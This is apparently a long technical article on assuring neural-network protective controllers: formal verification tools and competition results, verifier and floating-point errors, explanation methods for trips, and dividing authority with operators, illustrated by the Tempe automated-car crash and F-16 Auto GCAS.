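The field's standard example is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft and scores five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to turns in either direction. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of these networks, for instance that a network always advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so when that aircraft is close and on a collision course. Earlier tools had handled only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

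Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding values that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. A ReLU isn't linear, so Katz and colleagues represent each neuron by two variables, its value before and after the ReLU. The procedure runs as follows:

1. State the opposite of the property, such as "the intruder is close and the advisory is clear of conflict", as a set of constraints.
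2. Look for values that satisfy the linear constraints, temporarily allowing some pairs to violate the ReLU rule.
3. Correct the violations one at a time.
4. If necessary, split on a neuron and treat "on" and "off" as separate cases.
5. If some set of values satisfies everything, it is a counterexample. If every case is impossible, the property holds.

Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. In their experiments, however, Reluplex could leave many neurons unsplit.

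### What verifiers can prove now

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run every verification tool on cloud computers of equal cost. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a valid counterexample. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, or 94%. Like the other leading tools, it combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The table gives results for control, time-series and power networks.

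| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Most solved by one tool | Tools that reached that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 proved, 47 refuted | 3 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components, from time series | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 45 proved, 17 refuted | 7 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 59 proved, 1 refuted | 9 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 6 proved, 6 refuted | 3 |
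| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 proved, 12 refuted | 2 |
| Power-flow prediction | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 62 proved, 6 refuted | 1 |

The original ACAS Xu proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, the limit was 116 seconds per query, and the tool PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 46 queries. Refuted queries are as useful to an auditor as proofs. The ACAS Xu networks violate a quarter of the properties in the set. In a separate benchmark, four tools refuted all 50 monotonicity queries on ACAS Xu networks, although the organizers have not yet published a description of those queries.

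The component-life networks predict when a part will need maintenance and do not trip anything, but their input is the closest in form to that of a protective classifier. Their properties include robustness to changes of 5% to 40% in up to 16 inputs, local monotonicity, and rules that keep the output within a given range for given inputs.

No proof about a classifier that trips a grid relay or shuts down a reactor appears to have been published, though manufacturers may have done such work privately. The nearest example is *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019), which covers networks that label the operating state of a grid as safe or unsafe. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) proves that small disturbances do not change the output of a classifier that sorts anomalies in time series. It also derives general conditions under which any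 signal must receive a given label, but for only one type of anomaly. Such conditions are closer to what an operating domain requires.

The number of inputs is probably not the main obstacle, since EXL-50U's network has 160, fewer than the component-life networks. Its attention module may be harder to verify. If the module computes its multipliers from the input, as such modules usually do, the verifier has to bound products of two varying quantities. Image-recognition networks that rely on attention are difficult to verify even with fewer than 80,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 queries on them, although those networks have 3,072 inputs and the benchmark leaves out the easiest queries.

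The tools are also hard to connect to a real signal chain. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), non-standard preprocessing still makes real pipelines hard to verify. Developers can write the preprocessing as an extra layer of the network, but only if the verifier supports its operations. In power systems, the signals must also obey physical equations. For that reason, *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) concluded that α,β-CROWN could not then handle many grid problems directly. The power-flow benchmark avoids part of the problem by building the equations into the network.

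### Hazards outside the region

A proof for faults of up to 10 ohms gives no assurance about a fault of 1,000 ohms. An owner who relies on the proof must also show that real demands fall inside the region. Let u be the share of demands outside it and m the share of those that the classifier misses. If the proof is valid, the demands inside add no misses, and the classifier's PFD is

PFD = u × m

If m is unknown, the auditor has to assume it is 1. Meeting the transformer classifier's target of 0.0005 would then require 99.95% of demands to fall inside the region. Showing that would take 5,990 recorded demands, as many as testing the classifier directly.

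The proof reduces the number of demands needed for testing if the owner also tests the classifier outside the region the proof covers. If 368 recorded demands all lie inside the region, the owner can be 97.5% confident that at most 1% of demands fall outside it. If the classifier then detects all of 72 simulated demands from outside, the owner can be 97.5% confident that it misses at most 5% of such demands. Together these results support the target of 0.0005 for the probability of missing a demand with at least 95% confidence, using 440 demands instead of the 5,990 needed without the proof. The owner must fix the region before looking at the recorded demands, and the simulated demands must resemble the real ones that fall outside it. The recordings must also include the faults that older relays missed.

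The evidence that the demands fall inside the region is about the plant, so it remains valid after retraining. The owner has to repeat only the proof and the outside tests on the new model.

### Requirements missing from the property

A true property may still omit something that matters. Suppose engineers prove that the classifier trips on every window filled with fault current. The proof doesn't cover the partly filled windows just after a fault begins, which the detectors on the 90 kV line missed most often. Nor does it show that the controller trips in time if the trip logic requires three detections in a row. To show that, engineers would have to prove the property for every window position from a stated moment onwards, then add the trip logic's delay.

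An auditor can look for gaps in the list of properties by running the proofs on deliberately faulty networks, such as one that always trips or one with two inputs swapped. If a faulty network passes, the list lacks a property that would exclude it. The properties should come from the hazard analysis, preferably from someone other than the developer, who may be inclined to choose properties the network already satisfies.

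The competition's new specification language, VNN-LIB 2.0, can express properties that compare several runs of one network, such as monotonicity. Some tools verify a controller together with the system it controls, for example to check that a car keeps a safe distance for a set time. A protective classifier needs this kind of analysis if tripping changes the signals it reads next, as when a line recloses.

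### Arithmetic in the deployed controller

Most verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that uses exact real numbers, but the installed controller rounds its results. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 if the computer adds first, because the format cannot hold 2²⁴ + 1 exactly, and 1 if it subtracts first. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the same input can give slightly different scores.

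*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) warned that floating-point errors could invalidate a verifier's guarantee. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that soundness for the ideal network doesn't imply soundness for the deployed one. They also built networks that behave properly in the ideal model but differently on particular hardware or software. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

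Those networks were built to deceive, and an honest developer is unlikely to produce one by accident. In a small, ordinary network, rounding normally changes the score by far less than the 0.05 margin in the two-neuron example. The auditor can therefore ask for a proof that the score exceeds θ + δ, where δ is at least the largest possible rounding error. Engineers must calculate δ for the actual weights and hardware, because Szász and colleagues show that the rounding error can be arbitrarily large in a malicious network. This calculation matters most when the owner buys the model from someone else.

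Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers, is a cleaner solution. Szász and colleagues note that its rounding error has a known bound. The order of additions also does not affect the result, as long as no sum exceeds the format's range. Many protective classifiers are probably small enough to run this way, though their developers would have to repeat the accuracy tests after the conversion.

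### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are themselves complex programs with bugs. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate had the most such failures, 955, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one.

These totals probably understate the number of false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can detect a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. On the 200 queries about small attention-based image networks, a tool called ACT reported a proof for every query, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed any query for which they found a counterexample, so a tool that always returned "proved" might also have scored 100%. ACT may be better at this kind of network, but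 it gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition.

The competition's tolerance for rounding also allows two tools to reach opposite verdicts on the same query without penalty. If a counterexample violates the output condition only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it receives full points, but a tool that claimed a proof loses none. On 50 queries about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and refuted 16, while PyRAT refuted 17. The two tools must therefore have disagreed on at least one query, and neither received a penalty. Ladner and colleagues do not explain the disagreement, but the tolerance rule could account for it. An auditor can avoid such borderline cases by requiring a margin well above 10⁻⁴.

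Counterexamples are easy to check, because an engineer can feed the input to the deployed controller and observe whether it trips. Proofs are harder, but several checks can increase confidence in them:

- The auditor can first give the verifier queries with known answers. The competition includes 100 of these, along with networks that contain deliberately hidden counterexamples. SuperSimple, a minimal tool written for teaching, got 14 of the 100 wrong.
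- A second verifier can repeat the proof, provided that the two do not share code. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN, for instance, both use the same library to compute bounds.
- The verifier can write out its proof for a separate program to check. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, since it doesn't have to search for the proof.

Some verifiers already produce such proofs. VNN-COMP doesn't require them yet, but Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal.

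## Explaining why the controller tripped

A formal proof covers a whole region of inputs, but after a trip, engineers need to know which signals in one particular input pushed the score over the threshold and whether those signals came from a real hazard. For an overcurrent relay, they can identify the cause of the trip immediately by comparing the recorded current with the setting. A trained network gives only a score, so they need a separate method to find which signals produced it. These methods explain the model's output, not what happened in the plant. If a broken sensor caused the trip, a good explanation will identify that sensor's signal, but someone still has to discover that the sensor was broken.

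### Who needs the explanation

An operator may have only minutes to decide whether to restart, which is too little time to use a ranking of 304 features. The operator needs to know which few measurements the trip depended on, whether the sensors that took them are working properly, and whether any independent signal confirms the hazard. *An interpretable deep learning method for bearing fault diagnosis* (2023) similarly argues that operators of costly machinery need far more than a prediction alone.

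An engineer looking for a defect has more time and needs more detail. Reproducing the decision requires the full input window, the exact model file and the score. The engineer also needs to compare many decisions, because a single trip seldom reveals a systematic error.

A regulator asks whether the model relies on sound physics in general. *Cross-tokamak Disruption Prediction based on Physics-Guided Feature Extraction and domain adaptation* (2023) includes a simple check for this. Each feature adds one point to the model's total if it moves the prediction in the same direction as in a benchmark model built for a single tokamak, and subtracts one if it moves the prediction in the opposite direction. In the benchmark, for example, a higher loop voltage raises the predicted risk of a disruption. A high total shows only that the two models agree, so physicists still have to examine the benchmark.

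### Distance from the threshold

The simplest explanation is the margin, the distance between the controller's score and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.52 suggests a borderline case and 0.98 a clear one. The margin takes no extra computation, but it doesn't identify which signals caused the trip.

A large margin is also weak evidence that the decision was right. Oelhaf and colleagues counted how many decisions at the onset of a fault on the simulated 90 kV line had scores within 0.10 of the threshold, and found 47.6% for logistic regression, 3.9% for the convolutional network and 1.9% for the boosted trees. But the convolutional network missed 10.8% of those onset windows. Even if all its borderline decisions were misses, it missed at least another 6.9% of the windows with scores more than 0.10 below the threshold.

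A score of 0.98 also does not mean a 98% chance of a fault. Oelhaf and colleagues rescaled the scores to behave like probabilities, but they checked the rescaling only on the data they had used to fit it. They caution that the margin does not measure confidence or resistance to disturbances in the signals.

### Shapley values

Feature attribution divides the score among the input features. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which were developed in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the score and a baseline score.

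Suppose a controller with a threshold of 0.5 has two features, A and B. With both at their ordinary values, the score is 0.1. It is 0.3 if only A takes the value it had at the trip, 0.2 if only B does, and 0.9 if both do. The Shapley value of A is its average effect over the two orders in which the features can be added:

- Added first, A raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, a gain of 0.2.
- Added after B, A raises the score from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7.

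The average is 0.45. The gains for B are 0.1 and 0.6, which average 0.35. Together the two values account for the whole rise of 0.8.

These values don't show that neither feature alone would have caused a trip. A second controller can have the same attribution and behave quite differently:

| Features at their trip values | Score, original controller | Score, second controller |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
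| A only | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| B only | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In both controllers A receives 0.45 and B receives 0.35, but in the second one A trips the plant by itself. An operator who suspects sensor A would want to know which of the two is installed. The missing information is the interaction, the part of the score that appears only when both features are present:

0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5

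The Shapley method gives each of the two features half of their interaction. In the second controller, the interaction is zero. An auditor should therefore ask for the scores with each important feature alone, as well as the attribution.

For d features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every set S of features that excludes i

where |S| is the number of features in S and v(S) is the average score when the features in S keep their trip values and the rest take values from a set of reference data. As *CS-SHAP* (2025) explains, the need to go through these sets and estimate an average for each makes the calculation difficult. Thirty features have about a billion subsets, so software such as KernelSHAP samples them, and an auditor should repeat the calculation to see how much the answer varies.

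The explanation also depends on the choice of reference data. Mixing trip values with reference values can create signals that no plant would produce, such as the current of a short circuit with the voltage of a healthy line. The explanation then partly reflects how the model responds to impossible inputs.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one input changes slightly. It is quick to compute, but it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input. Integrated gradients cover a longer range. They average the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x and multiply it by the change in that input:

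IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path)

The two-neuron network used earlier to illustrate proofs shows how far such methods can differ. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.6 its score is 0.05, just enough for a trip. With zero as the baseline for both inputs, four methods give these results:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −2 |
| Change in score due to this input, compared with setting it to zero | −0.2 | −1.2 |
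| Shapley value | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.625 | −0.825 |

All four methods show that x₂ lowered the score. By one method x₁ had no influence, by another it opposed the trip, and by the other two it favoured the trip. The arithmetic is correct in all four, but each method answers a different question about the same function, so a developer should state the question before choosing the method. Trying several methods and reporting the most plausible answer explains very little.

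### The smallest change and the nearest precedent

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have prevented the trip. In the two-neuron example, raising x₂ from 0.6 to 0.625 is enough. A verifier can prove that no smaller change would have worked, which makes this one of the few explanations with a guarantee. For a missed trip, the engineer looks for the smallest change that would have caused one.

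When a network has hundreds of inputs, the smallest change that would have altered its decision is often a set of tiny adjustments to many samples, which corresponds to no physical event. Engineers can avoid this by varying physical parameters instead. For example, a protection engineer can use a simulator to check the claim that the relay would have tripped if the fault resistance had been below 40 ohms. For an operator, replacing one sensor's signal at a time is probably more useful, because it shows whether a single bad sensor could account for the trip.

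Comparison with past events also suits operators. The software finds the recorded events closest to the new one and shows what each turned out to be. If the three closest were all harmless transformer energisations, the operator has good reason to suspect a spurious trip. The software should also show how far each one is from the new event, because even the closest recorded event may not resemble an unfamiliar one at all.

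Similarity depends on what the software compares. Raw waveforms may differ in ways that the classifier ignores, so developers often compare the network's internal values. But events with similar internal values can still fall on opposite sides of the threshold. When Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues copied fault detectors between simulated relays, they found no consistent link between error rates and the distance between the relays' internal values. For fault-free windows, a larger distance tended to go with fewer false positives.

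### Explanations of fusion predictors

Fusion researchers have studied explanations more than most other researchers. *IDP-PGFE* (2022) presents a disruption predictor for the J-TEXT tokamak, built from physics-based warning signs, and explains it with Shapley values. The paper describes interpretable disruption prediction as still in its infancy.

In *Interpretable statistical feature engineering for early disruption prediction*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied 1,178 recorded discharges from the Indian tokamak ADITYA, 541 of which disrupted. Because ADITYA's discharges last only about 120 ms, the researchers used just the first 20 to 50 ms of each. They summarised each of six signals with five statistics: the mean, the variance, two measures of the shape of its distribution, and a measure of how its energy spreads over time scales. A decision tree selected the most useful of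 these 30 features, and a random forest used them to predict disruptions.

A forest using 11 selected features had an AUC-ROC of 0.87 with the first 40 ms of data, compared with 0.85 for one using all 30. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so removing 19 features did not visibly reduce performance. The smaller forest missed 28 of 108 disruptions and raised 23 false alarms in 128 normal discharges. (The text gives 108 normal discharges, but the reported accuracy fits 128.) The forest was not used to control anything, and its error rates would be too high for most protective functions.

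Although the features are readable, the model combines the votes of 200 trees of unlimited depth, and nobody could follow one decision through all of them. The selected features also vary with the length of the window. The mean of the bolometer signal, which measures total radiation, is selected at 25 ms, dropped at 30 ms and selected again at 35 ms. Only the average light from carbon impurities was selected at every length. Agarwal and colleagues interpret these changes as the physical development of a disruption, but some may instead come from the decision tree, which can easily switch between features that carry similar information.

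In *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025) applied Shapley values to a predictor of tearing modes, instabilities in which a tokamak's magnetic field lines break and reconnect. They trained it on 6,050 discharges from DIII-D, 1,476 of which had a tearing mode, and ran it live in 11 more. Its predictions were right in nine of the 11. In three of the 11, its warnings made the control system redirect a microwave beam rather than shut down the tokamak, and no tearing mode appeared.

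The Shapley values describe a different model from the live predictor. In the live predictor, inputs such as heating power and overall pressure had such large values that they hid the effects of the plasma's internal profiles, so Farre-Kaga and colleagues trained a second model on only seven profiles, including temperature, density and rotation. Its AUC-ROC was 0.82, compared with 0.85 for the live predictor. Physicists may learn something about the plasma from the analysis, but an auditor shouldn't accept it as an explanation of what the live predictor did.

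Farre-Kaga and colleagues used the 11 experimental discharges as reference data. If they had used all of DIII-D's discharges, the experiment's unusually high pressure would have outweighed everything else. In the discharge without beam control, rising electron temperature added 0.15 to the predicted risk and changes in rotation subtracted 0.1. They concluded that high core temperature was the main cause of the mode, but Shapley values alone can't support that claim about the plasma. Pressure is the product of temperature and density, and all three were inputs, so the method could have divided one physical cause among them in several ways. They acknowledge that correlated inputs make the analysis harder.

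Rotation generally lowered the predicted risk, as physicists expect, which may somewhat reassure a regulator. The two failed predictions are less reassuring because in both, another kind of instability triggered the tearing mode, and the model had no input that could reveal it. Shapley values divide the score among the model's existing inputs, so they cannot identify a missing one.

*Hierarchical Multi-to-Single-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Disruption Prediction in EAST* (2026) applied integrated gradients to one recorded discharge in which radiation from impurities led to the disruption. The method pointed to a radiation signal, and a heat map of the camera images was consistent with this. One discharge with a known cause illustrates the method but can't show how often the method is right.

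### Explanations of fault classifiers

Explained classifiers are much rarer in grid protection. Oelhaf and colleagues reviewed 119 studies and found that researchers had seldom used explanation methods, which the reviewers consider important for operators' trust. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) lists uses of Shapley values elsewhere in power systems, such as assessing stability and diagnosing risks to transmission lines.

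*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) explains a neural network that classifies faults from six currents and voltages. KernelSHAP ranks the current in phase A as the most influential input, with an average effect of 0.13. The three phases of a balanced line are physically alike, so a regulator might ask why phase A ranks highest. Perhaps the data contained more faults on that phase. The framework also explains two individual decisions, one of them wrong. In the wrong one, the contributions seemed to point to a fault, and nothing in them revealed the error, because Shapley values show how a model reached its score but not whether the score is correct.

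To look for a defect, an engineer can also train a simple second model, called a probe, to read information from the network's internal values. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues did this with their fault detectors, whose task didn't require information about where a signal came from. The probe identified the correct relay in 26.6% of windows, compared with 12.5% by chance, and the relay's bus in 70.9%, compared with 50% for always guessing the largest group. The internal values therefore contained some information about location, which fits the rise in false positives when the detectors were moved to another bus. But the researchers point out that this doesn't prove that the network used the information or that it caused the errors. To test that, an engineer would have to remove the information and measure the errors again.

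### Testing an explanation

Before anyone uses an explanation as evidence about a trip, testers should check that it depends on what the model learned. They can replace the trained weights with random numbers and run the explanation method again. If the explanation hardly changes, it reflects the shape of the signal rather than the network's training. This is a real danger with waveforms, because almost any method will highlight the abrupt start of a fault. *Fault Detection and Classification of Aerospace Sensors* (2022) describes its network as explainable because the heat map covers the part of the signal where the fault occurs. A method that only highlighted sudden changes might pass the same inspection.

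Testers can also request an explanation for the opposite decision. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows a photograph of a dog whose heat map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its heat map for "transverse flute". Such a map shows where the evidence lies but not how the network uses it. *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* (2026) found that Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from a network's last convolutional layer, gave different maps for different classes, while FullGrad, which uses all layers, gave nearly identical ones.

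A deletion test checks whether the features named in an explanation matter. The tester sets them to reference values, runs the controller again and compares the fall in score with the fall after deleting the same number of random features. This test distinguishes the two controllers in the Shapley example. Deleting B lowers the original controller's score to 0.3, which prevents the trip, but lowers the second controller's score only to 0.55, so it still trips.

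Deletion tests can fail when features duplicate each other. If the controller's output were 0.9 with feature A alone, B alone or both, deleting either one would change nothing, so neither would appear to matter. Testers should therefore delete related features together as well as separately. They also need plausible values to replace the deleted ones.

The most direct way to test an explanation method is to plant a known cause. Testers add a small constant offset to one channel in every fault recording, train a copy of the model on the altered data, and confirm that the model's score falls when they remove the offset. A sound method should then identify that channel. An easier test is to apply the method to an ordinary overcurrent rule, where the right answer is the current. Physical experiments can serve the same purpose. *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage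 circuit breakers* (2025) mentions a study that used Shapley values to explain faults the researchers had deliberately introduced into a breaker. A method that passes such a test can find a cause of that kind but may still miss more complicated ones.

### Whether to require readable models

A model is readable if a person can follow it from input to output, as with a short list of rules, a small decision tree, or a sum of a few terms. Developers can also constrain a model so that its score never falls when the current rises. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for such models instead of opaque ones with explanations attached. She reasons that an explanation matching the original model everywhere would equal that model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. An engineer who finds a problem then has to troubleshoot both the explanation and the original model.

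Her argument about mismatch is aimed mainly at explanations that imitate a model with a simpler one. Shapley values don't imitate the model, and they can be exact for a given set of reference data. Their related weakness is that they leave out information, as the two controllers with the same attribution show.

Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed data set. Being able to read the models helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. The most accurate models they found used a few meaningful features. But the project used inspection records and repair tickets and didn't need answers in milliseconds, so its results may be weak evidence about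 models that use raw waveforms.

Farre-Kaga and colleagues take the opposite view, that restricting a network to make it interpretable can lower its accuracy, though they did not test this. The detectors on the 90 kV line provide better evidence of a loss, since logistic regression missed far more fault windows than the boosted trees did with the same features. It was also slower to trip. Among the faults each model detected, 95% of first trips came within 14.0 ms for logistic regression and 2.4 ms for the trees. Logistic regression was slower because it detected faults later, not because it took longer to compute. Explaining a trip need not delay it, because software can compute the explanation afterwards.

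This comparison doesn't settle the dispute. A weighted sum of 304 features is hardly readable, and Oelhaf and colleagues did not follow Rudin's advice to refine the features repeatedly or try a small decision tree. Developers can also build known physics into part of a network. In their review, Oelhaf and colleagues suggest embedding grid equations or relay logic in trainable models, but found that protection researchers had barely explored this.

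It is reasonable to require the developer to build the best readable model they can and test it on the same events as the opaque model, with the same limit on spurious trips. If the readable model meets the failure targets, the owner has little reason to accept the opaque one. On the 90 kV line, logistic regression failed to detect about one fault in 430 in time. That would be too many for the hypothetical transformer, which has a limit of one in 2,000, but acceptable where the target was one in 100.

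## Dividing authority between the controller and its operators

Long before any trip, operators decide whether to switch the controller on. They can seldom do anything useful during the trip itself. Engineers may then take days to explain the trip, but operators have to decide much sooner whether to restart the plant.

### Before a trip

Arming a controller means connecting its output to the actuator, and inhibiting it means temporarily blocking its trips, for instance during maintenance. Arming should take more effort than disarming. Test cars run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group followed this rule, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The operator had to pull up a knob and press a button to engage the automated driving system, but could disengage it by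 braking, steering, accelerating or pushing the knob down. The software blocked engagement outside the routes that the group had mapped. Heavy rain and snow were also outside the operating domain, but the group relied on the operator to observe that limit. An auditor should ask which limits the software enforces and which it leaves to the operator.

An inhibited controller misses every demand. If demands are equally likely at any hour, inhibiting the controller for a fraction u of the time adds about u to its probability of failure on demand (PFD). A PFD target of 0.001 therefore allows at most 8.8 hours of inhibition a year, even if nothing else fails. Staff could exceed that limit by forgetting one inhibit overnight. Each inhibit should have an owner, a reason and an expiry time. If people may still be working on the equipment at expiry, an alarm is safer than automatic re-arming.

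Turning on one protective function can turn off another. Engaging ATG's system automatically switched off the collision warning and emergency braking that the car's maker, Volvo, had installed. ATG and Volvo told investigators that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and that the brake module could not prioritise between two braking commands. An auditor should test which functions remain active in each mode.

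Operators need a display that shows whether the controller is armed, inhibited or tripped, and who or what inhibited it. If they can also adjust the threshold, they could set it to 0.99, and the display would still show the controller as armed even though it might hardly ever trip. Operators should choose only between settings that engineers have tested, and the display should show which one is in use.

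### Override and warning during a trip

The time available for an override varies enormously between systems.

| System | Time available | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| EXL-50U tokamak | 15 ms, the shortest warning its developers count as timely | Nothing |
| Simulated 90 kV line | 40 ms, the limit in the detector study | Nothing |
| Uber test car | 1.2 s from detecting the emergency to impact | Steer or brake, if already watching the road |
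| Jewel defibrillator | At least 8 s from alarm to shock | Press a button, if conscious |

Designers can create time by adding a warning stage, which delays the trip so that somebody can cancel it. Let a be the share of spurious trips that operators rightly cancel, and b the share of real trips that the warning spoils, either because the delay makes them too late or because operators wrongly cancel them. With D demands and S spurious trips a year, and a missed trip doing c times the harm of a spurious one, the warning is worth its delay only if

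aS > cDb

For the hypothetical transformer, D is 0.1 and S is 0.05. If c is 100 and operators cancel half the spurious trips, the warning would do more good than harm only if b were below 0.0025, or one spoiled trip in every 400 real ones.

The Jewel can meet such a condition because a patient in cardiac arrest cannot press the button, so patients cancel few of the shocks they need. Few industrial hazards prevent people from cancelling a trip when it is needed.

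### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an ATG test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system was controlling the car's steering and speed, and one operator sat in the driver's seat. Investigators used recorded data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
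|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
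| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The system detected the woman in good time but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although ATG trained its operators to expect them. The car needed to avoid her whatever she was, so the wrong classification mattered mainly because the software used it to predict her path.

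ATG defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. ATG did this because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. Other vehicles had already rear-ended its test cars 25 times in 18 months, though NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false braking.

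The suppression works like a rule that requires several detections in a row before a trip, but here it used up one second of the 1.2 left before impact. The operator received no alert when the suppression began. When it ended, the software could brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so the design called for an alert and a gradual slowdown instead.

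Removing the one-second wait alone would not have reduced the impact speed much. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within the design limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have lowered it from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Under the limit of 5 m/s³, full braking took over a second to build up. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that ATG adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

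Volvo's disabled system might have done better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the company was testing its own product. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a crash dummy, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

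### The operator as a safeguard

ATG relied mainly on the operator for protection in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and, NTSB concludes, could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. NTSB gives her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and ATG's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

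Her glances also show how little protection such an arrangement offers. Even if she had responded perfectly whenever she was looking up, she would have missed 34% of hazards that arose at random and needed an immediate response. Her presence would then have reduced accidents by a factor of about three, which is less than the factor of ten between one safety integrity level and the next. The estimate comes from one distracted operator on one trip, but an owner who claims that a human monitor reduces risk by more should have to demonstrate it.

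An earlier alert might have let the operator stop the car in time. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had responded as quickly to an alert when the software first detected the woman the car later hit, she would have had 2.6 seconds left before impact, and stopping the car took about 2.1 seconds. But the software first classified the woman as a vehicle outside the car's path. An alert for every such object would sound almost constantly in traffic, and operators would soon ignore it.

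### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters gives the human a different role. It takes control of the aircraft but uses no learned model. A monitor predicts the aircraft's trajectory and compares it with stored terrain heights. If a collision is imminent, a controller rolls the wings level and puts the aircraft into a climb. Systems that only warn the pilot have saved many lives, but they don't help a pilot who is disoriented or unconscious.

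The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide from a group developing open-source versions, lists three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. If the system cannot verify its orientation data, for instance, it inhibits itself.
2. Do not interfere. It must not act unless a collision is imminent.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft, even though recovery is the system's purpose. This order makes sense because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, and an unnecessary climb can itself disorient a pilot. Suppose one controller misses 1% of demands, but its spurious trips lead operators to inhibit it 10% of the time. It then misses 10.9% of demands overall, so a controller that misses 5% but stays armed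 is more dependable.

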